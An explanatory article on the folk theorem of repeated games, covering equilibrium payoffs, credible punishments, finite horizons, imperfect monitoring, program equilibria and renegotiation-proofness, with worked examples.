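# The folk theorem of repeated games and the problem of too many equilibria

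## What the folk theorem says and why it is true

The folk theorem is a family of results in game theory, the mathematical study of situations in which each person's best choice depends on what others choose. It applies to games that the same players play repeatedly, with no known last round. If the players care enough about the future, self-interest alone can sustain almost any division of payoffs, as long as each player gets more than the lowest payoff the others could force on them. Economists use the result to explain how cartels hold together without contracts, why countries keep trade agreements that no outside authority enforces, and how farmers manage a shared pasture. Because self-interest can sustain wasteful and lopsided arrangements as well as cooperative ones, it is hard to predict how people will actually play.

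### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

The players play the same game, called the stage game, in every round. A common choice is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players decide at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each cell of the table lists player 1's payoff first.

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

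Defecting earns a player 1 more than cooperating, whatever the other player does. Two self-interested players who meet once therefore both defect and get 0, although each would get 1 if both cooperated. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by deviating alone. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium of this game.

A strategy in the repeated game is a rule for what to choose in each round, given what has happened so far. According to Wolitzky (2024), in *Repeated Games with Public Monitoring*, players need patience, enough information about past choices, and punishments they would really carry out to do anything other than repeat a one-shot equilibrium. The basic theory meets the information requirement by assuming perfect monitoring, meaning that everyone sees every past choice.

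Patience enters through the discount factor, δ, a number between 0 and 1. It is the weight of next round's payoff relative to this round's. It can equally be the chance that the game goes on after each round, so that δ = 0.9 describes a game with an expected length of ten rounds. A player who receives u₁, u₂, u₃ and so on has an average payoff of

(1 − δ)(u₁ + δu₂ + δ²u₃ + …).

Multiplying by 1 − δ puts the total back on the scale of the stage game, so a player who gets 1 in every round has an average payoff of 1.

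Suppose both players use grim trigger, the strategy of cooperating until someone defects and then defecting forever. A player who keeps cooperating averages 1. A player who defects gets 2 in that round and 0 in every later round, an average of 2(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good when 1 ≥ 2(1 − δ), or δ ≥ 1/2.

Fudenberg and Maskin (1986) point out in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* that below that threshold the only equilibrium is defection in every round. For players who do not randomize, the reason is short. Cooperating lowers a player's payoff by 1 now, and when δ is below 1/2 only a later average above 1 can make up for it. If both players cooperate in some round, both need to average more than 1 afterwards, which is impossible because their payoffs in a round never add up to more than 2. If they never cooperate in the same round,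 their payoffs in each round add up to at most 1, so a player who cooperates can average more than 1 afterwards only if the other averages less than 0. That can't happen in equilibrium, because the other player can always get at least 0 by defecting.

### Which payoffs an equilibrium can reach

Equilibrium payoffs must meet two conditions. They must be feasible, which means that players can reach them by mixing or alternating outcomes of the stage game. They must also give each player at least their minmax payoff, the lowest payoff the others can force on a player who responds as well as possible. In the prisoner's dilemma, the worst a player can do to an opponent is defect, and the opponent's best reply is to defect too, so the minmax payoff is 0. Payoffs that give every player more than their minmax payoff are called individually rational.

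On a graph with one player's payoff on each axis, the feasible and individually rational payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma fill a four-sided region with corners at (0, 0), (1.5, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1.5), where (1, 1) is mutual cooperation. The region also includes (1.4, 0.2), which the players reach if player 2 cooperates in every round while player 1 defects in 40% of them. Player 2 accepts this because the alternative is permanent mutual defection, which gives a payoff of 0. The arrangement holds if δ is at least 5/6.

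In the 1950s several game theorists conjectured that rational players should be able to cooperate if the game went on long enough. The idea became common knowledge in the field and, as Rosenmüller notes in *Folk Theorems*, no one explicitly claimed authorship, hence the name. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in 1956 that people keep many agreements only because cheating would destroy the chance of later ones. The mathematician Robert Aumann gave the precise general statement and proof in 1959, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Robert Aumann’s and Thomas Schelling’s Contributions to Game Theory* (2005), written for the Nobel prize the two men shared. Aumann's version also covered deviations by groups of players acting together.

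The proof generalizes grim trigger. Take any feasible payoffs that give each player i an average vᵢ above the minmax payoff mᵢ. In each round, the players use a public random draw to choose an outcome of the stage game, with probabilities that produce these averages, and then play it. If player i alone deviates, the others hold i to mᵢ forever. If several players deviate at once, nobody reacts, because a Nash equilibrium only has to rule out gains from deviating alone.

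Write bᵢ for the player's best payoff anywhere in the stage game and wᵢ for the worst. A deviator gets at most bᵢ in the current round and mᵢ on average afterwards, which comes to (1 − δ)bᵢ + δmᵢ. An obedient player gets at least (1 − δ)wᵢ + δvᵢ, even if the coin has just picked that player's worst outcome. So nobody deviates as long as

δ(vᵢ − mᵢ) ≥ (1 − δ)(bᵢ − wᵢ).

As δ approaches 1, the right side approaches 0 and the left side approaches vᵢ − mᵢ, which is positive. The inequality therefore holds for every player when δ is above some threshold, and the plan is a Nash equilibrium. If the players have no public coin, they can get as close as they like to the target payoffs by rotating through the outcomes in the right proportions.

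This argument depends on the gap between vᵢ and mᵢ. *Repeated Games with Complete Information* (Sorin, 1992) gives an example, due to Forges, Mertens and Neyman, in which two of the three players have no such gap. These two compete for a prize of 1 in each round, and each can secure an average of 1/2 by choosing at random. The third player has no choices to make and receives 1 in only one of the four possible outcomes. If the first two alternated between that outcome and one in which the other player wins the prize, all three would average 1/2. But 1/2 is the minmax payoff for each of the first two, so they can't be threatened with anything lower. At every discount factor they choose at random, and the third player averages 1/4.

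### Threats that nobody would carry out

In his Nobel lecture, *War and Peace*, Aumann (2005) uses a two-player game to show what is wrong with eternal punishment. Rowena chooses between an even division, which gives her and Colin 10 each, and a greedy one, which gives her 100 and him 1. At the same time, Colin chooses whether to acquiesce or to punish, and if he punishes, both get nothing. In a single round, Rowena is greedy and Colin acquiesces. In the repeated game, Colin can threaten to punish forever if she is ever greedy, and when δ is at least 0.9 the even division is a Nash equilibrium.

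But suppose that Rowena is greedy anyway. To punish her, Colin would have to accept 0 in every remaining round, when acquiescing would bring him at least 1. He has no reason to carry out his threat, and if Rowena can work that out, it does not deter her. Nash equilibrium allows such threats because it only requires that no player would gain by leaving the expected path, and on that path Colin never has to punish. Game theorists therefore turned to subgame-perfect equilibrium, a stricter concept that Reinhard Selten introduced. Its strategies form a Nash equilibrium after every possible history, including those that begin with a broken agreement, so players would carry out every threat.

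The threat to play a one-shot equilibrium in every later round passes the test easily. If everyone plays that equilibrium regardless of the past, a player's choice today doesn't affect what the others do tomorrow, so the player can do no better than the one-shot best reply, which they are already playing. Modica (2025) uses this argument in a short proof that repeating a one-shot equilibrium is always subgame perfect. In *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames*, Friedman (1971) used such an equilibrium as the punishment. The players follow the plan until someone deviates, then play the one-shot equilibrium forever. If the players are patient enough, this threat supports any feasible payoffs that give every player more than the one-shot equilibrium does.

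Grim trigger in the prisoner's dilemma is a case of Friedman's construction. Mutual defection there pays exactly the minmax payoff, so the credible punishment is also the harshest possible one. Fudenberg and Maskin showed in *Nash and Perfect Equilibria of Discounted Repeated Games* (1990) that when this is so, subgame-perfect equilibria reach the same payoffs as Nash equilibria at any given δ. The construction also explains price-fixing. Suppose n identical firms share the monopoly profit until one of them undercuts the price, after which they all price at cost and earn nothing. A firm that undercuts takes the whole market once instead of keeping 1/n of it forever. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences derives the condition for collusion to hold, δ ≥ 1 − 1/n, which is 1/2 for two firms and 0.9 for ten.

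However, Friedman's threat to return to the one-shot equilibrium does not deter a player who prefers that equilibrium. Rowena gets 100 in hers, more than an even division would give her, so the threat cannot make her accept one. For the same reason, when two firms choose quantities, the threat cannot sustain an outcome in which one firm, the leader, makes the other accept less than its one-shot profit.

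### Punishing those who fail to punish

In 1976 Aumann and Lloyd Shapley removed this limit for players who do not discount at all, and Ariel Rubinstein did the same independently. Aumann and Shapley's proof was first published in *Long-term competition* (1994). Such players care only about their average payoff over the infinite future, which no finite number of rounds can change. If one player deviates, the others hold that player to the minmax payoff just long enough to wipe out the gain, and then everyone returns to the plan. Because the punishment is finite, it doesn't lower the punishers' averages. Every feasible and individually rational payoff can therefore be achieved in a subgame-perfect equilibrium. Arguments of this sort can support almost any pattern of behavior. In one of Sorin's illustrations, two players are friendly only in prime-numbered rounds.

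Rubinstein (1979), in *Equilibrium in supergames with the overtaking criterion*, used a measure by which finite losses do count. A player prefers one stream of payoffs to another if its running total eventually moves ahead and stays ahead. Players now need a motive to punish, so anyone who fails to punish is punished in turn. If Colin lets Rowena off, she punishes him by dividing greedily; if she fails to, he punishes her, and so on. Aumann compares this to a driver who does not offer a policeman a bribe for fear of being reported, while the policeman refuses bribes for fear that the driver will report him.

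The ladder breaks once players discount, and Fudenberg and Maskin built a small game to show it.

| | Player 2: C | Player 2: D |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: C** | 1, 1 | 0, −2 |
| **Player 1: D** | −2, 0 | −1, −1 |

In this game, C is better than D whatever the other player does, and both players do best when both play C. The minmax payoff is 0, because a player facing D does best by playing C. Suppose a public coin chooses (C, C) with probability 0.6 and (D, D) otherwise, for an average payoff of 0.2 each. By the folk theorem, this arrangement should be an equilibrium among patient players, even though both would do better by always playing C.

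A player who switches to C in a (D, D) round gains 1. The opponent can respond by playing D, which holds the deviator to 0 instead of 0.2, so it takes five rounds to cancel the gain. The punisher gets −2 in each of those rounds. Without discounting, the punisher will carry out this punishment only if refusing would bring at least 59 rounds of punishment, and whoever has to inflict those 59 rounds must in turn face at least 653 for refusing. These growing threats work if players do not discount. But at δ = 0.9, all future rounds together weigh only nine times as much as the current round, so even an endless punishment lowers its victim's payoff by no more than 9 × 0.2 = 1.8. Deterring the first deviation now takes eight rounds, which lower the punisher's payoff by about 12.5, and no threat is big enough to make that worthwhile. A higher δ only moves the failure to a later punishment in the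 sequence, since Fudenberg and Maskin show that each punishment requires a higher δ than the one before, and the required δ approaches 1.

### Two players who discount

Their solution replaces the ladder with a single punishment. If either player deviates, both minmax each other for a fixed number of rounds and then return to the plan. If either deviates during the punishment, it restarts.

In the example a single round of (D, D) is enough. Take δ = 0.9 and a player who has to play D, either because the coin has picked it or because a punishment is under way. Obeying brings −1 now and an average of 0.2 from the next round on:

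0.1 × (−1) + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.08.

Switching to C gives 0 now, since the other player is playing D, and then a round of punishment, whose value is the same 0.08 but one round later. Deviating is therefore worth 0.9 × 0.08 = 0.072, less than the 0.08 from obeying. When the coin picks (C, C), neither player can gain by deviating, because 1 is the highest payoff in the game. So neither player ever wants to deviate, on the plan or off it. The scheme works whenever the value of obeying, −(1 − δ) + 0.2δ, is at least 0, which means δ is at least 5/6.

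The punishment works because a player cannot escape it by deviating. While the opponent is minmaxing, a deviator gets at most the minmax payoff, and then the punishment starts again. The general proof for two players needs only a punishment of the right length, long enough to outweigh the best one-time gain and short enough that going through it and returning to the plan is still worth more than the minmax payoff. Such a length always exists when δ is close to 1, because a one-time gain then weighs very little and each extra round of punishment lowers the overall value only slightly. Therefore, if the players are patient enough, every feasible and individually rational payoff of a two-player game is the average payoff of some subgame-perfect equilibrium.

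The equilibrium in the example gives each player 0.2, while in the one-shot equilibrium both play C and get 1. Repetition has made them worse off, even though the threats are credible and neither player has made a mistake. The folk theorem does explain cooperation, as people often say, but the same proof also supports equilibria in which the players harm each other in ways neither would choose in a single meeting.

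### Three or more players

With three players, mutual punishment may be impossible, because the actions players 2 and 3 use to minmax player 1 need not minmax player 2 or 3. The punishers then have to accept lower payoffs for a while, and punishing can hurt them more than it hurts the player being punished. Fudenberg and Maskin solve this by rewarding the punishers afterwards. The others minmax a deviator j for long enough to cancel the gain from deviating. Play then switches permanently to a new plan, in which j gets somewhat less than under the original plan and every other player gets a small bonus, ε, above what they would have got if they had been the deviator. A punisher who shirks becomes the next target and loses the bonus forever. The punishers' losses last for a fixed number of rounds, so for δ near 1 the permanent bonus outweighs them, however small ε is.

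Sometimes the punishers can keep a deviator's payoff low enough only by choosing their actions at random. The other players can see those actions but not whether they were chosen at random. The strategies therefore make each punisher's later rewards depend on that punisher's actions, so that the punisher is indifferent among them and has no reason not to randomize.

All this depends on being able to reward the punishers without also rewarding the deviator. Fudenberg and Maskin guarantee this with a condition they call full dimensionality, which requires the set of feasible payoffs to have as many dimensions as there are players. From a point inside such a set, one can raise or lower any player's payoff slightly without changing the others'.

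The theorem can fail otherwise. In their counterexample, three players each choose between two options, and everyone gets 1 if all three choices match and 0 if they don't. Any two players can hold the third to 0 by choosing differently from each other, so the minmax payoff is 0 and an average payoff of, say, 0.1 is individually rational. Yet no subgame-perfect equilibrium gives the players an average payoff below 1/4, for any δ below 1.

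To see why, consider the probability with which each player picks the first option. Two of the three probabilities must lie on the same side of 1/2 (or on it). If the third player picks the option those two favor, all three match with probability at least 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. So in every round, some player can secure a payoff of at least 1/4. Let w be the lowest average payoff in any subgame-perfect equilibrium. The player who can secure 1/4 now will get at least w afterwards, because play after a deviation must also be an equilibrium. So w ≥ (1 − δ)/4 + δw, which simplifies to w ≥ 1/4. Punishment fails here because the three players always receive the same payoff, so any reward for the punishers also goes to the deviator.

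Players' interests rarely coincide this closely, and the theorem requires less than full dimensionality. *The Folk Theorem for Repeated Games* (Abreu, Dutta and Smith, 1994) proves that the theorem holds if no two players have equivalent utilities, meaning that no player's payoffs are just another's on a different scale.

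## Known endings, imperfect observation and programs that read each other

The proofs so far assume that no player knows which round will be the last and that every player sees all past choices. If the players do know which round is the last, cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma can disappear entirely.

### A known last round

Suppose two players know that they will play the standard prisoner's dilemma exactly 1,000 times. In round 1,000, no later round can reward or punish them, so both defect, whatever has happened before. Both know this in round 999, so they know that their choices then cannot change what happens in the final round, and they defect again. The same reasoning applies to round 998, and so on back to the first. Defection in every round is the only equilibrium, however patient the players are. By contrast, grim trigger can sustain cooperation in a game that lasts only ten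 rounds on average, as long as the players never know that a round is the last.

This backward unraveling works because the dilemma has only one equilibrium, so play in the last round is the same after every history. Benoît and Krishna (1985), in *Finitely Repeated Games*, proved that a folk theorem still holds under weak conditions, mainly that the stage game has several equilibria. For example, the standard dilemma can be given a third action, E, with payoffs of −1.5 each if both players choose it and −2 each if only one does.

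| | Player 2: C | Player 2: D | Player 2: E |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: C** | 1, 1 | −1, 2 | −2, −2 |
| **Player 1: D** | 2, −1 | 0, 0 | −2, −2 |
| **Player 1: E** | −2, −2 | −2, −2 | −1.5, −1.5 |

(E, E) is an equilibrium even though E looks useless, because a player who expects the other to choose E does best by choosing it too. If the game lasts two rounds, the players can agree to cooperate in the first and play (D, D) in the second, or (E, E) if either has defected. Without discounting, keeping the agreement yields 1 + 0 = 1, while defecting in the first round yields 2 − 1.5 = 0.5. The threat is credible because (D, D) and (E, E) are both equilibria of the last round. In a game of 100 rounds, the same threat sustains cooperation in the first 99.

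Longer games allow much more than this. *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games* (Benoît and Krishna, 1996) gives a proof that sets aside a final stretch of rounds in which the players cycle through each player's best and worst one-shot equilibria. If someone deviates before the stretch begins, the players instead play that person's worst equilibrium throughout it. A longer stretch makes a bigger threat, and once the threat is big enough, the earlier rounds can use the punishments and rewards of the infinite game. The stretch has a fixed length, so it hardly affects the average payoff of a very long game. The theorem again supports bad outcomes as well as good ones. With E available, players can hold each other to a payoff of −1.6 (by playing E 80% of the time and D otherwise), so a long game has equilibria far worse than permanent mutual defection.

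This proof needs every player to have two different equilibrium payoffs. In *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for the Perfect Finite Horizon Folk Theorem*, Smith (1995) found that it is enough for one player to have them, if the other players can be added one after another. The two payoffs make it possible to discipline the first player, whose actions can then create a good and a bad outcome for a second player, and so on until everyone is included.

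Cooperation can unravel even in a game without a last round. Benoît and Krishna describe a dilemma in which each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect, while a player who cooperates with a defector gets −3. The chance of another round starts close to 1 and falls toward 1/2, but never reaches it. If defecting on a cooperator yields 5, the only equilibrium is permanent defection, because the future eventually becomes worth less than the gain of 3 from defecting, and cooperation unravels backward from that point. If defecting on a cooperator yields 4, patient players can reach any feasible and individually rational payoff. Cooperation therefore depends on whether the later part of the game still holds a large enough threat.

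### Doubts about the other player, and deposits

Fudenberg and Maskin note that people seem to cooperate in long games with a known end. They build on a 1982 explanation by David Kreps and others, in which players are not quite sure that their opponent is rational. Suppose each player has a 1% chance of being a "crazy" type who always plays grim trigger. A rational player who defects gets 2 now and nothing afterwards. One who cooperates until the other defects gets 1 in every remaining round if the opponent is crazy, and at worst loses 1 once if the opponent is rational. With n rounds left, cooperating is worth at least 0.01n − 0.99, which is at least 2 when n is 299 or more. In a game of 10,000 rounds, rational players therefore cooperate in at least the first 9,702, even though each knows that the other is probably rational.

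Grim trigger is only one possible irrational type. Fudenberg and Maskin prove that a suitably chosen type, even with an arbitrarily small probability, can approximately support any feasible and individually rational payoff of a two-player game. They saw some hope of rejecting equilibria that rely on implausible types, but Benoît and Krishna showed that this hope was mistaken, because a single type, a player indifferent among all outcomes, supports the whole set of payoffs.

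Another approach is to give players something to lose until the game ends. In *Refundable Deposits* (2026), Salizzoni, Mergoni Cecchelli and colleagues let each player pay a fixed sum to a neutral intermediary after every round. The intermediary returns the money at the end of the game, but the first player to break the agreement forfeits their deposits, and everyone then plays the one-shot equilibrium that is worst for that player.

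For example, players could play three rounds of the standard dilemma with δ = 0.9 and deposit 0.5 after each of the first two. In the last round, defecting yields 2, while cooperating yields 1 plus the returned deposits of 1, so defecting gains nothing. In the second round, cooperating and depositing is worth 1 − 0.5 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.3, compared with 2 for defecting. In the first round, it is worth 0.5 + 0.9 × 2.3 = 2.57, again compared with 2. However long the game is, the stake must be at least as large as the last-round temptation to defect, which is 1 here. Salizzoni and colleagues calculate that two or three rounds are enough for most versions of the dilemma used in well-known studies.

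Players pay the deposits voluntarily, and in a long game this costs them little because their only loss comes from waiting to get the money back. But the intermediary has to observe what everyone does and refund the deposits as promised, so the scheme brings back a limited form of the outside enforcer that the folk theorem was supposed to make unnecessary. Someone also has to choose which agreement the deposits will protect, because they can protect almost any agreement that gives each player more than their worst one-shot equilibrium.

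### Noisy signals that everyone sees

Firms in a cartel often cannot see how much their rivals sell. They see the market price, which falls when somebody cheats but also when demand is weak. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, model such a cartel. When the price drops below a set level, the firms abandon the agreement and compete for a while. In equilibrium nobody cheats, so weak demand causes every price war, and all the firms know it. They still have to compete when the price drops, because otherwise cheating would be profitable.

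The standard dilemma can show how much this costs. Suppose the players see only a public signal, which is bad with probability 0.1 if both cooperate and 0.5 if one defects. (The payoffs in the table are now averages, so that a player cannot work out the other's action from a single round's payoff.) After a bad signal, a public coin ends cooperation forever with probability q. While cooperation lasts, its average value v satisfies

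v = (1 − δ) + δ(1 − 0.1q)v.

A player who defects once gets 2(1 − δ) + δ(1 − 0.5q)v instead. Defecting therefore gains 1 − δ now and loses 0.4δqv later, and the mildest punishment that deters it makes the two equal. False alarms reduce each player's payoff by 0.1δqv, which therefore equals (1 − δ)/4. Substituting this into the equation for v gives v = 0.75, so the players lose a quarter of the value of cooperation. Because v doesn't depend on δ, more patience doesn't reduce this loss once δ is high enough for the scheme to work (about 0.77).

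This calculation sums up everything after today in one number, the average payoff the players can expect from then on. Dilip Abreu, David Pearce and Ennio Stacchetti turned the idea into a general method in 1990. They treat each round as a one-shot game in which a player receives today's payoff, weighted by 1 − δ, plus a promised future average, weighted by δ. The promises may depend on the signal, but they must themselves be equilibrium payoffs. If players can produce every payoff in some set using only promises from the same set, all of them are equilibrium payoffs. This lets theorists find the possible payoffs without describing complete strategies.

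In the example, patience does not help because a bad signal gives no information about who defected, so both players have to be punished. Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin (1994), in *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information*, showed that this problem disappears if, for any two players, a deviation by one never produces the same signal probabilities as a deviation by the other. If there are two bad signals, for example, one may be more likely when player 1 defects and the other when player 2 does. After the first signal, the players can move to a plan that gives player 1 less and player 2 more, so little of the total payoff is lost, and patient players can get as close to full cooperation as they like. The signals can be very noisy, as long as the two players' defections affect their probabilities differently.

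### Signals that only one player sees

With private signals, the players no longer share a history. Suppose both are meant to cooperate, and only player 1 sees a bad signal. If player 1 trusts that player 2 is cooperating, the signal must be a false alarm, and starting a punishment would only provoke player 2. But if players ignore bad signals, defection goes unpunished. Even a player who wants to punish doesn't know whether the other has seen anything or would recognize the punishment as a punishment.

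One solution is to make the other player's information irrelevant. In what theorists call a belief-free equilibrium, each player's strategy leaves the other indifferent between actions whatever has happened. In the standard dilemma with δ = 0.9, consider a player who starts by cooperating and then follows these rules:

| Last round | Chance of cooperating now |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 1 |
| I cooperated, the other defected | 8/9 |
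| I defected, the other cooperated | 1/9 |
| Both defected | 0 |

If this player is about to cooperate, the opponent averages 1 by cooperating, and also by defecting, since 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 8/9 = 1. If the player is about to defect, the opponent averages 0 either way. The opponent therefore never needs to guess what the player has seen, and loses nothing by following the same rules. When the signals are slightly noisy, small changes to the probabilities make the opponent indifferent again. In 2002, Jeffrey Ely and Juuso Välimäki used this method to prove a folk theorem for the prisoner's dilemma with nearly accurate private signals. In other games, belief-free equilibria may reach only some of the payoffs.

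*Test-then-Punish* (Capitaine, Scheid and colleagues, 2026) describes Takuo Sugaya's 2022 proof of a general folk theorem for private monitoring. In the proof, players judge each other over long review phases instead of single rounds, and use their actions as a code to tell each other when to punish. The proof shows that suitable strategies exist, but it doesn't offer a procedure that people could readily follow.

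When players can communicate, whether the folk theorem holds can depend on who can talk to whom. *A Folk Theorem for Indefinitely Repeated Network Games* (Benso, 2025) studies players who see and message only their neighbors in a network. News of a deviation has to pass through players who may lie about it, perhaps to collect the reward for punishing an innocent player. If the payoffs make it possible to reward punishers, the folk theorem holds for every such game exactly when the network stays connected after the removal of any one player. Otherwise a single player could control all the news between two parts of the network.

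Capitaine and colleagues study an easier problem, in which everyone sees every action but not the probabilities behind it. If an agreement allows one player to defect at random in 40% of rounds, for example, the other needs a way to tell whether the real figure is 50%. In their solution, the players run a statistical test on each other's past actions and switch permanently to a one-shot equilibrium if the test rejects the agreed probabilities. Anti-doping authorities similarly check whether an athlete's blood values over time fit natural variation.

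One version of the test keeps the chance of ever punishing an innocent player below a chosen limit, even over an infinite game, but it deters only players who deviate in the same way in every round. The other version tests each block of rounds separately and deters any kind of deviation, but it doesn't limit the chance of a false alarm over the whole game. Slow detection also requires players to be more patient. If a threshold of δ = 0.5 is enough when detection is immediate, an average delay of 20 rounds raises it to roughly 0.97, because δ²⁰ must then reach 0.5.

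### One round, but readable code

Repetition works because players can respond to what others have done. If players submit programs that can read one another's code, they can respond to what the others are going to do, and a single round is enough. A Nash equilibrium among such players is called a program equilibrium. Moshe Tennenholtz proved in 2004 that program equilibria can achieve any individually rational payoffs that the players can reach by randomizing independently. The programs also carry out threats automatically, so Colin could make a threat of eternal punishment credible to Rowena, which he could not do on his own, by submitting a program that he can no longer change.

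For the prisoner's dilemma, Tennenholtz's proof uses a program that cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of itself and defects otherwise. If both players submit this program, they get 1 each. If only one does, the other gets at most 0. The program is very brittle, as Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) point out in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*. If two people write it independently and one names a variable differently, their programs defect on each other, although they were meant to do the same thing. Other researchers have designed programs that cooperate if they can prove that the opponent will. These programs tolerate differences in wording, but proving anything about a large neural network may be impossible.

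Caspar Oesterheld proposed a simpler program in 2019. With a small probability ε it cooperates immediately. Otherwise it simulates the opponent's program playing against it and copies the result. When it meets another copy of itself, each simulation can start another, but each level has a chance ε of stopping. At ε = 0.1 the chain has nine simulations on average. The last program in the chain cooperates and each program above it copies that move, so the original program cooperates too.

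Now suppose the opponent submits a program that defects with probability q. Oesterheld's program then defects with probability (1 − ε)q. In the standard dilemma, defecting always gains a player 1, and the other's defection always costs 2, so the opponent's payoff is

1 + q − 2(1 − ε)q.

This is at most 1 when ε is at most 1/2. The condition is the same as the one for grim trigger, δ ≥ 1/2, with 1 − ε in place of δ, because the chain of simulations works like a repeated game that continues with probability 1 − ε after each round.

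With three players the method fails. Each program would have to simulate two others, each of which simulates two more, and the simulations multiply faster than they stop. At ε = 0.1 the chance that they ever finish is at most 1/9. Cooper and colleagues solve this by having all the programs read the same sequence of random numbers, which determines how many earlier rounds each program simulates. To simulate everyone in those rounds, a program passes on a shortened sequence, so the simulations must end. Cooper and colleagues prove a full folk theorem with this shared randomness, showing that the programs can achieve all feasible and individually rational payoffs for any number of players.

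Without shared randomness the theorem fails. In one counterexample, three pirates have 30 pieces of gold. If all cooperate, they get 10 each. If one defects, he gets 14 and the others get nothing, unless both of them have hired a lawyer, in which case everyone gets 9. Ten each is individually rational, so Tennenholtz's copying programs can achieve it. Programs that rely on simulation cannot, because the punishment works only if both of the other pirates detect the defection. Each program now draws its own number of imagined rounds and detects only defections in rounds before that number. A pirate can therefore submit a program that defects only when its number is high. Deterring every pirate from doing this would require the second pirate's number to be usually higher than the first's and the first's to be usually higher than the second's, which is impossible.

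The difficulty disappears when each player's payoff is the sum of separate effects from each player's action, as in the standard dilemma. For such games, Cooper and colleagues prove a folk theorem without shared randomness, but it covers only payoffs that the players can reach by randomizing independently. They leave open exactly which payoffs simulation can achieve in other games.

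## Which equilibrium gets played: theory, evolution, experiments and pricing algorithms

The folk theorems show that patient players can sustain nearly any outcome. In the standard prisoner's dilemma with δ above 1/2, both permanent cooperation and permanent defection are equilibrium outcomes. Jean Tirole called the multiplicity of equilibria "an embarrassment of riches" in 1988, and Fudenberg and Maskin complained in 1993 that "the theory does not make sharp predictions". Rasmusen (1992), in *Folk Theorems for the Observable Implications of Repeated Games*, put the complaint more strongly, arguing that an observer sees only a finite stretch of a repeated game and that perfect equilibrium rules out virtually nothing that could happen in it. For instance, any ten rounds of moves by patient players can begin an equilibrium if the players will then cooperate forever provided everyone has made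 the prescribed moves, and defect forever otherwise.

Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, quote Tirole's remark and Fudenberg and Maskin's, but reply that the theory can still be proved wrong by evidence. In the standard dilemma, it allows only defection when δ is below 1/2, so people should cooperate less below that threshold than above it. A sharper prediction for patient players requires a reason why they would settle on one equilibrium rather than another.

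### Threats that both players would rather drop

One possible reason is that players can talk. If they can agree on a good equilibrium before the game, they can presumably talk again after someone breaks the agreement. Under grim trigger, both players would be better off forgiving a defection and starting again. But if both expect forgiveness, a defector gains 1 and loses nothing later, so the threat no longer deters defection.

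Ray (2006), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, shows the same paradox in a game of only two rounds. The stage game has a good equilibrium that gives each player 3 and a bad one that gives each 1. A third outcome gives each player 4, but either could gain 1 by deviating from it. The players can still reach it in the first round by agreeing to play the good equilibrium in the second if both comply and the bad one if not, since a player who deviates then gains 1 in the first round but loses 2 in the second. But if they can talk again before the second round, they will choose the good equilibrium whatever happened in the first. This removes the threat, so the most each player can get over the two rounds falls from 7 to 6.

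In 1989, Farrell and Maskin, in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, and Bernheim and Ray, in *Collective dynamic consistency in repeated games*, independently worked out what conditions a threat must meet to survive renegotiation. Both pairs start from the same condition, which Farrell and Maskin call weak renegotiation-proofness. An equilibrium meets it if none of the ways it can continue after different histories is worse for both players than another. Grim trigger fails because permanent defection is worse for both players than the cooperation it is meant to protect.

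Cooperation survives if the punishment hurts only the offender. Suppose both players cooperate until one defects. In the next round the offender does penance by cooperating while the victim defects, and then they both go back to cooperating. An offender who refuses must do the penance in the following round instead.

In the standard dilemma, a defector gets 2 and then −1 in penance, while a player who keeps cooperating gets 1 in both rounds. A player gains nothing by defecting if 2 − δ ≤ 1 + δ, or δ ≥ 1/2. An offender who does penance gets −1 and then 1. An offender who refuses gets 0, because the victim is defecting, and then −1 in the postponed penance. So the offender accepts if −1 + δ ≥ −δ, which again means δ ≥ 1/2. The victim gets 2 in the penance round, the highest payoff in the game, and so has no wish to forgive. At δ = 0.75, the offender averages 0.5 from the start of the penance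 and the victim 1.25, compared with 1 each under cooperation. No alternative within the plan is one that both would prefer.

One round of penance therefore sustains cooperation at the same discount factors as grim trigger. Van Damme (1986), in *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, proved that patient players can support every feasible and individually rational outcome of the dilemma with punishments that benefit the punisher. The weak condition thus eliminates some strategies but no payoffs. Even permanent mutual defection satisfies it, because play continues in the same way after every history, so there is no other continuation to compare it with.

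Farrell and Maskin's strong condition also compares an equilibrium with other equilibria that pass the weak one. In the standard dilemma, this leaves patient players only the efficient payoffs, those at which neither player can gain without a loss to the other. They lie on the line from (0, 1.5) through (1, 1) to (1.5, 0), excluding the two endpoints. The condition rules out permanent defection but barely restricts how the players divide the gains, so it still allows the lopsided arrangement that gives one player 1.4 and the other 0.2.

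In other games renegotiation restricts the division too. The prisoner's dilemma is unusual because a player can hold an offender to the minmax payoff while doing very well. Farrell and Maskin calculate the limits on each firm's share when two firms with no costs face linear demand and split the monopoly profit. If the firms choose quantities, each must get more than 1/9 of the profit under the weak condition and more than 1/4 under the strong one. If they choose prices, each must get almost a third under the weak condition, and no equilibrium meets the strong condition when the firms are very patient.

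Renegotiation can even make cooperation impossible. In a version of stone, paper, scissors, a win is worth 1 and a loss or a tie is worth 0. The players could average 1/2 each by avoiding ties, but the only payoffs that pass the weak condition are those of the one-shot equilibrium, 1/3 each. The offender can earn at least as much as the punisher whatever mixture of moves the punisher chooses, so no punishment singles out the offender. But Evans and Maskin (1989), in *Efficient Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Games*, proved that almost every two-player game has an efficient equilibrium that passes the weak condition if the players are patient enough.

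In *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games*, Cavounidis, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) propose a refinement that requires each player's strategy to remain optimal at every sufficiently high discount factor. If players see all past actions, a version of the folk theorem still holds.

### Evolution and the problem of neutral strategies

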